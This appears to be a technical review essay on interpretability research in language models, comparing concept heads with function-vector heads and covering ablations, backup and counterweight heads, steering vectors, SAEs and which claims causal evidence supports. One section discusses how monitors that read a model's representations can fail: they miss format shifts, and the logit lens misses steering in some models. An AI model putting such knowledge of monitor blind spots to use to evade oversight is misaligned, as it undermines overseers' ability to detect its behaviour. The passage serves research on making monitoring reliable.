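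The accuracy figures also bear on the main experiment, where removing heads in order of repetition-like attention did up to 11.2 points more damage than random removal, while removing novelty heads usually did less damage than random removal. But when the random heads came from similar layers, removing only 25 of them did roughly as much damage as removing 130 repetition heads. (Pinier and colleagues chose the number 25 to make the damage similar.) Removing repetition heads therefore does unusually little damage for their depth. Concept heads occupy many of the same layers, so depth could also explain a good part of their 20.7 points.

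### The word grid

The clearest candidate for a by-product comes from a different kind of task. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and recorded the words along a random walk over it, as in "apple bird milk sand". The model saw only this list and had to continue it with a grid neighbour of the last word.

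After about 1,000 words, Llama 3.1 8B gave roughly 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. The model's internal vectors changed too. When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each word and plotted the two directions in which the averages varied most, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words' vectors:

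$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word i, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation "allows the model to perform well" on the task.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed a simpler explanation. Induction heads can solve the task by copying a word that followed the current word earlier in the sequence. Previous-token heads help by recording, at each word, which word came just before it. In a random walk, any word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying gives valid answers without any map of the grid.

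Arditi tested this by removing heads from the same model:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Shape of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Grid |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Grid |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Grid disrupted |

Removing 32 other randomly chosen heads left accuracy at about 0.85. The second row is the most informative because the grid remained while accuracy fell by more than half. Whatever the grid contributes, it can't produce good performance without the induction heads.

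Previous-token heads could also create the grid as a side effect. They add information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours. Arditi imitated this by giving each word a random vector $e_i$ and mixing once:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

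where $N(i)$ is the set of word i's neighbours. The random vectors showed no structure, but the mixed ones formed a clear grid. It is easy to see why. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so their cosine similarities start near 0. After mixing, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have a similarity of about 0.4, because each vector now includes a quarter of the other. Two middle words on a diagonal have about 0.1, because they share two neighbours, and words three or more steps apart stay near 0.

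The toy model leaves out the transformations that real heads apply to what they copy. It also doesn't account for a delay that Arditi points out, in which previous-token heads are active from the start of the text but the grid becomes clear only after many words. The ablations don't show that induction circuits are solely responsible for the model's accuracy. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy was still about twice the chance level of 0.19, and it kept rising as the text got longer.

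### Evidence that the model uses the grid

Park and colleagues had run a small causal test. They took the vector for the last word and changed its position along the two main directions to match another word's. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Matching three directions raised this to 68%. They regarded the test as a proof of concept and concluded that these directions have some causal effect but don't fully explain the predictions.

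Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried removal instead. Ransome used ten walks over the same grid to find three dimensions that captured most of the variation in where the grid appeared, then deleted them from the residual stream. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect. Removing 32 heads that appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and also deleting the three dimensions reduced it to 20%. Ransome concludes that these heads help partly through the grid.

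Both experiments face the same objection. The directions along which the 16 words differ most also help distinguish the words, and an induction circuit has to identify the current word before it can look up what followed it. Altering these directions could therefore disrupt ordinary copying, even if the model never uses the grid as a map. Deleting random dimensions doesn't rule this out, because three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost no information about the words. A better control would delete three dimensions that separate the words equally well but don't arrange them in a grid.

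In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) copied the residual stream at the last position of a prompt based on a grid into a prompt based on a ring. By layer 30 of 32, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, even for pairs that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. They took this as evidence that the model does more than copy pairs it has seen. However, those pairs were new only to the ring prompt. The grid prompt was a walk of 1,400 words over 24 connections, so it crossed each connection about 58 times on average. An induction circuit could have copied the neighbours from earlier in the grid prompt, and the transferred activation would then already contain the result.

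Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering result is harder to explain away. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations recovered 45% of the preference for grid neighbours, while a random vector of the same length recovered 2%. But steering the model towards pairs absent from the prompt was much harder, and those are the pairs for which a representation of the layout would be most useful. They conclude that copying and such a representation work in parallel.

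Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, also argued against pure copying. On a larger grid, Gemma 2 27B predicted new five-word walks about as well as walks that had appeared once before. This rules out copying whole sequences, but an induction circuit needs only pairs of adjacent words, and all the pairs in a new walk could have appeared earlier.

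Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use the grid for a task that copying can't solve. They gave four open-weight models a random walk on the grid, then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two steps below it. The models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers concluded that the representations were largely inert. But they also found that the words' vectors reflected the grid less faithfully in the rule examples than in the walk. The models may have failed partly because their representation of the grid had weakened by the time they had to apply the rule.

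The grid is easier to explain as a by-product than concept heads are. Mixing adjacent words in the walk produces a grid because those words are neighbours on the grid. An open-ended antonym prompt in French and a multiple-choice one in English have few words in common, so mixing alone can't make a head's output similar in both. If concept vectors are a by-product, they must come from a computation that has already identified the relation. Hosseini and colleagues give another reason not to generalise from the grid. They measured how straight the path of activations became from word to word. Straightness tracked performance on the grid task but not on tasks with a few separate examples, such as countries and capitals.

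### Backups and counterweights

Even if a careful ablation showed that removing concept heads doesn't reduce performance, the heads could still be a backup, or other components could have compensated for their loss.

McGrath and colleagues traced this kind of self-repair to two sources. When they disabled an attention layer, later attention layers increased their contribution. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's favoured answer, also lowered it less once that score had fallen.

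In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the GPT-2 small circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing its three main name-copying heads changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57. Also removing the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate effects. They also proved that each head's activity, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model may not be enough to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

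Their solution is to measure each head's ablation effect twice. Let $\delta z_u$ be the change in the model's output scores when head u is removed from the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ the change when a set of main heads S is already gone. If $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, the score for head u is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

An irrelevant head scores zero and a backup scores above zero. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups.

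The same comparison would work for concept heads, with function-vector heads as the set S. Removing 125 function-vector heads from Llama 70B pushed accuracy below chance, which is evidence that concept heads can't fully take over from them. Concept heads might still be a partial backup, but detecting that would require removing few enough function-vector heads that accuracy could still drop further.

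Some apparent backups may not switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' signal gradually, writing λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite verdict. Within this range, another component's contribution to the right verdict followed a straight line:

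$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A hypothetical component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$ contributes −0.2 in the intact model, so it works against the right verdict. When the main signal disappears, it contributes +0.1. A researcher who compared only these two states would think it was a backup that had switched on, but it follows the same rule in both. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

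Of the 81 components the researchers tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, which they would not have done for a component that switched on suddenly. The share of counterweights is high partly because the researchers looked for components that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

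A null result for concept heads could also come from counterweights, which differ from backups in that they normally oppose the concept heads. The model could be using the concept heads constantly, and removing them could still leave accuracy almost unchanged because the counterweights' opposing effect shrinks too. The cancelling heads found in small Pythia models might behave this way, but nobody has varied their input gradually to check.

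### Reading function-vector heads after removing concept heads

A more decisive experiment would remove the concept heads and record the function-vector heads' outputs as well as the model's accuracy, because accuracy alone leaves too many explanations open. Pinier and colleagues did something similar one step earlier in the circuit, where they removed repetition heads and examined the concept heads. When they removed concept heads, they measured the model's answers but not the function-vector heads' outputs.

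For antonyms, the researcher would disable a group of concept heads that includes no function-vector heads, then add up the function-vector heads' outputs to get a new function vector. The researcher would add the new vector and the normal one separately to the bare query "clean" and compare how often the model answers "dirty". This would be a better comparison than cosine similarity, because format dominates these vectors. Finally, the researcher would restore the function-vector heads' normal outputs but leave the concept heads disabled.

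| Role of the concept heads | New function vector | Accuracy without concept heads | Accuracy with normal function-vector outputs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier stage of the same pathway | Works poorly | Falls | Mostly recovers |
| A separate route that the model uses | Works normally | Falls | Stays low |
| A backup | Works normally | Little change | Little change |
| A by-product | Works normally | Little change | Little change |

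The weakest form of the single-circuit hypothesis and the view that the two jobs are stages of one pathway both predict the first row. The separate-mechanisms view is compatible with any other row. Gong and colleagues' method could then distinguish a backup from a by-product.

The removal would have to be thorough. In Pinier and colleagues' experiment, the pattern could still be decoded perfectly from the later concept heads after every removal. If the relation is copied as widely, disabling 20 concept heads would leave it available from others, and the function-vector heads would appear independent of it while still using it. The researcher should therefore check that the relation can no longer be decoded before measuring anything else.

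Depth also limits which concept heads could matter, because a head can influence only later layers. On the pattern task, about half of Llama 70B's top 150 concept heads were in layer 33 or beyond. If the same is true for antonyms, about half of the top concept heads come too late to influence the function-vector head in layer 31 that had a large effect in every cross-format test.

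## What a dissociation would mean for interpreting models

Researchers read a model's representations to find out what it is doing, and change them to control what it does. If the heads that best represent a task are mostly not the heads that make the model perform it, two common inferences fail: that the model uses a concept in any component where researchers can read it, and that a component holds the abstract concept if changing that component changes the model's behaviour.

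### Two antonym cases

An observer can read the antonym relation from the outputs of Llama 3.1 70B's concept heads in all three formats that Opiełka and colleagues tested. But patching didn't identify these heads, and their summed output could barely make the model produce an antonym when the prompt contained no examples. The model may use the heads in a way that neither test detects, but showing that would require other evidence.

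We can't infer that a function vector encodes an abstract concept from the fact that it causes a behavior. In the "salty" test, the vector from English examples promoted "sweet", as an abstract idea of opposites would, but the vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model open a bracket.

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar failure in three models that judged whether sums were correct. The researchers searched for a subspace of the activations that controlled the verdict, and found one that could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. The subspace encoded the verdict the model was about to give, though the intervention made it look like a representation of arithmetic truth. On new examples, a probe of the subspace predicted the model's verdict perfectly but predicted whether the sum was correct no better than chance, which is possible only if the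 model was wrong about half the time on those examples.

Even if there is a dissociation, a reading that works across formats still shows that the model has information about the relation, and a successful intervention still shows that a component affects answers on prompts like those tested. A component that passes both tests over the same range of formats would support the stronger claim. The antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come close to meeting this standard, since they were shared between three languages and changing them changed the answer in each.

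The gap between representation and behaviour may also depend on how researchers intervene. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved activations along paths that followed different geometries, and reported in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) that representation and behaviour share a geometry. We therefore shouldn't assume that the two dissociate everywhere.

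### What causal evidence licenses

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers name the exact quantity they want to know and then check whether their evidence could distinguish it from the alternatives. They work through the example of a model refusing a request. The same analysis for one head and the antonym task would look like this:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more |
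|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the relation in the head's output | The relation can be decoded from this head | The model uses this head to produce antonyms |
| Patching the head makes "dirty" more likely | Changing this head changes answers on the tested prompts | This is the antonym mechanism, or it works in other formats |
| A causal model shows that a different output from the head would have changed the answer on one run | The head made the difference on that run | The head makes the difference on other prompts |

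The last row requires a model of what would have stayed fixed while the head changed, which patching alone doesn't supply.

Joshi and colleagues call a vector that steers successfully a "control handle". To argue that it is also a variable in the model's own computation, they would want evidence that it transfers to other kinds of prompt, is specific to the concept, and combines properly with the model's other computations. Concept vectors steer less effectively than function vectors but transfer better, so by that criterion they have the stronger claim to being variables in the model's computation.

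They estimated that 53.5% of published claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, but this estimate depends a good deal on wording. It fell to 47% when they excluded gaps that came only from conventional phrasing. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations, and people checked some of them. When seven language models classified the same claims, the share ranged from 34% to 66%.

Even within the paper, "encodes" has two meanings. The annotation rules treat it as a counterfactual claim, the strongest kind, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. By the checklist's standard, a probing study that says a head encodes antonyms has not overclaimed. Researchers would do better to state what they measured than to look for the right verb.

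### Do steering vectors contain the concepts they steer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. If an antonym steering vector contained the concept of an antonym, we might expect an antonym feature among its largest components.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested this expectation on 950 concepts, using four steering methods at five layers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The concept's own feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four of the 950. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Some methods produced vectors that seemed to match SAE features, but the matching features were mostly for formatting and syntax. The vectors that changed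 behaviour most were nearly at right angles to the concept features.

If an SAE fails to recover the concept, the concept may still be present, because the fault may lie in the SAE. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found two reasons why SAEs give misleading breakdowns of steering vectors. SAEs are designed for ordinary activations, and steering vectors fall outside that range. SAEs also can't represent negative amounts of a feature. Suppose an antonym vector equals the antonym feature minus the plural feature. The SAE can't subtract the plural feature, so it must leave that part out or approximate it with other features.

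The dictionary may also lack the right feature. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an engineer could look for an honesty feature in an SAE and not find one. Even a feature with the right label may track its concept poorly. In *AxBench*, the benchmark that supplied most of Shukla's concepts, Wu et al. found that SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts, while simple differences between average activations were among the best methods.

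A feature that detects a concept may also be the wrong one for producing it. Nadaf cites a finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), that the same feature rarely does both. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs across three models and found a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between how interpretable an SAE was and how well it steered. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs would steer better about 65% of the time.

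The SAE's reconstruction is less likely to explain the near-right angles, since comparing two directions doesn't require reconstructing anything. But the comparison still depends on Shukla having the right feature for each concept, and a strong vector could contain a small but effective concept component. Shukla's results are therefore good evidence that steering can succeed without a match to a known concept feature, but much weaker evidence that the concept is missing from the vector.

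### A function vector for the wrong task

A 2026 experiment on month arithmetic shows how a vector can pass the standard checks and still carry the wrong task. The prompts gave Llama 3.2 3B examples that moved each month forward by a fixed number of months, so a shift of three turned "March" into "June". The researchers made a function vector for each shift from 0 to 11. They repeated this with examples drawn from all 12 months and from sets of nine, six or four.

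The vectors passed three checks. The model could do the task from the examples, vectors made from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, and adding even the worst vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 8% to 26%.

But with the vectors from the four-month sets, the model usually output a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift. A neighbouring month is right or nearly right for shifts of 0, 1 and 11. A model that got only those three shifts right would score 25%, so the average accuracy didn't show the failure.

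The control exposed it by counting both kinds of answer on the nine shifts where they differ. The margin below is the share of answers that are correct minus the share that are neighbouring months.

| Months used in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | −0.46 |
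| January to April | 3.0 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | −0.94 |

The choice of examples therefore determined which task the vector carried. The September-to-December vectors gave a neighbouring month every time, even when the query was one of those four months, so they hadn't just stored the examples. The model could also still infer the intended shift from the prompts. It performed that shift better with examples from the smaller sets than with all 12 months, including on months that the examples left out. The experiment covers one model and one family of tasks, so the result may not hold for word relations.

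This would be easy to check with antonyms. A vector made only from examples about temperature and size might encode "name another word on the same scale". A researcher could add it to queries such as "hot" and count how often the model answers "warm" and how often it answers "cold".

### Monitoring a model by reading its representations

A monitor can be useful even if it reads a by-product that the model doesn't use, provided the by-product reliably predicts behaviour. The danger is that fine-tuning or a new kind of prompt could change the by-product without changing the behaviour, or the reverse.

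A monitor based on concept heads might correctly detect antonyms in a prompt that mixes antonyms and French translations, but still fail to predict that the model will translate the next word. A monitor based on function-vector heads, if trained on open-ended prompts, could miss antonyms in multiple-choice ones, where the same heads write a nearly orthogonal vector. Designers would need to test either monitor on formats outside its training data, and on prompts where the task shown and the task performed differ.

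Monitors may also need to detect when someone else has steered the model. Nadaf warns that the logit lens can miss this, and the risk seems to depend on the model family. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, an antonym vector raised the lens's top-ten accuracy, in the largest case from 0% to 100% of prompts. In Llama and Gemma, steering left almost no trace in the lens's output on tasks where the lens had shown nothing before.

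Inspecting the vector itself would not help much. Nadaf projected each function vector onto the model's vocabulary and looked at the top 50 tokens. On average, 0.3% to 3.5% of them were correct outputs for the task, depending on the model. The tokens were incoherent even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. A monitor that looked for the task instead of the answer might do better, but Nadaf did not test one.

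### Steering in a new format

Opiełka and colleagues recommend function vectors for the strongest control within a format and concept vectors for more reliable control across formats. The second recommendation is useful only if the prompt already introduces the task, because concept vectors alone can barely get a model to perform it.

It makes sense to check that a vector works well in its own format before trying it in a new one. In Nadaf's study, a vector's accuracy on its own template correlated strongly with its accuracy on others (0.80 to 0.93), although those templates only reworded the request.

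Multiple-choice questions are harder for any fixed vector because the right letter depends on the order of the options. With four options, a vector that always promotes "A" will be right about a quarter of the time. To do better, the vector has to make the model select the right option. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) suggests that fixed vectors may not be enough to control operations like copying, because the effects of the features involved rarely follow one stable direction.

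Higher accuracy after steering can also be misleading. According to *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering that appears to repair a model's reasoning often just makes the model favour one label. The paper proposes testing the same intervention on rules the model already handles well. For example, a researcher could add the antonym vector while the model answers multiple-choice plural questions it normally gets right, and see whether its answers shift towards one letter.

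### Inferring shared computation from similarity to the brain

Models and people sometimes represent things in similar ways, but that may not mean they solve problems in similar ways. Opiełka and colleagues present their study as a test of one step in that inference: whether the abstract representations that psychologists associate with human analogy drive a model's performance. Their results suggest that these representations are not the main driver. On the pattern task, a head's similarity to EEG recordings was almost unrelated to its patching effect.

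EEG also doesn't show which part of a person's brain activity produces the answer, so a match between an attention head and a recording connects two observations, neither of which identifies a cause. Two students might both sort antonyms into one pile and plurals into another, yet find the missing word in quite different ways.

Interventions on the model could provide better evidence. If brain-like heads carry out a computation that people share, removing them should make the model's mistakes less like human mistakes. Removing other heads should not have this effect, even when it lowers accuracy by the same amount.

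### Two methods that measure different things

However, patching and RSA measure different things, so they can pick out different heads even if the model has only one mechanism. RSA would favour an early head that writes a pure antonym signal, and patching would favour a later head that uses the signal to make "dirty" more likely.

The reply works against any argument that relies only on the two lists of heads. Low concept scores for the causal heads don't answer it either, because later heads in a single pathway could mix the relation with the format. To answer it, researchers have to apply the same test to both sets of heads. Patching across formats and removing heads on the pattern task both do this, and function-vector heads had the larger effect in both experiments. But patching one head at a time misses heads that work only as a group, and the removal experiment didn't control for depth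 or for heads on both lists.

The steering test with mixed prompts best answers the objection that the two sets of heads differ only in how the researchers found them. The prompts and the measure were the same for both vectors, yet the vectors made the model write different things. But vectors from two stages of one pathway would also steer the model differently, so none of these experiments establishes separate mechanisms.

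The two inferences remain unjustified even if we accept the reply. If patching and RSA measure different things, a high score on one can't substitute for a high score on the other.

### What to report

Joshi and colleagues end their paper with a checklist of seven items. It asks researchers to state what they measured, what kind of evidence that provides and what kind the claim needs, and then to check that the evidence is strong enough. They should also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the variations they tested and the limits of the claim. For a claim that a component represents a task, the dissociation makes three details essential:

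- The range of formats, including languages and question types, given separately for the reading and for the intervention. The claim should cover only formats that both included.
- The rule for selecting the component, including the score, the prompts, the number of candidates and how varied the examples were.
- The interventions, including whether the researchers changed components singly or in groups, and what controls they used. If they made no interventions, they should say so.

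The claim "head 18 in layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B represents antonyms" might be rewritten to meet this standard as: "This head ranked among the top five of the model's 5,120 heads by average patching effect over seven relations, including antonyms, in every transfer between English, French and multiple-choice prompts. No head had much effect on multiple-choice prompts. The study did not remove the head or compute its concept score for antonyms alone." This version omits "represents" because patching results can't support it.
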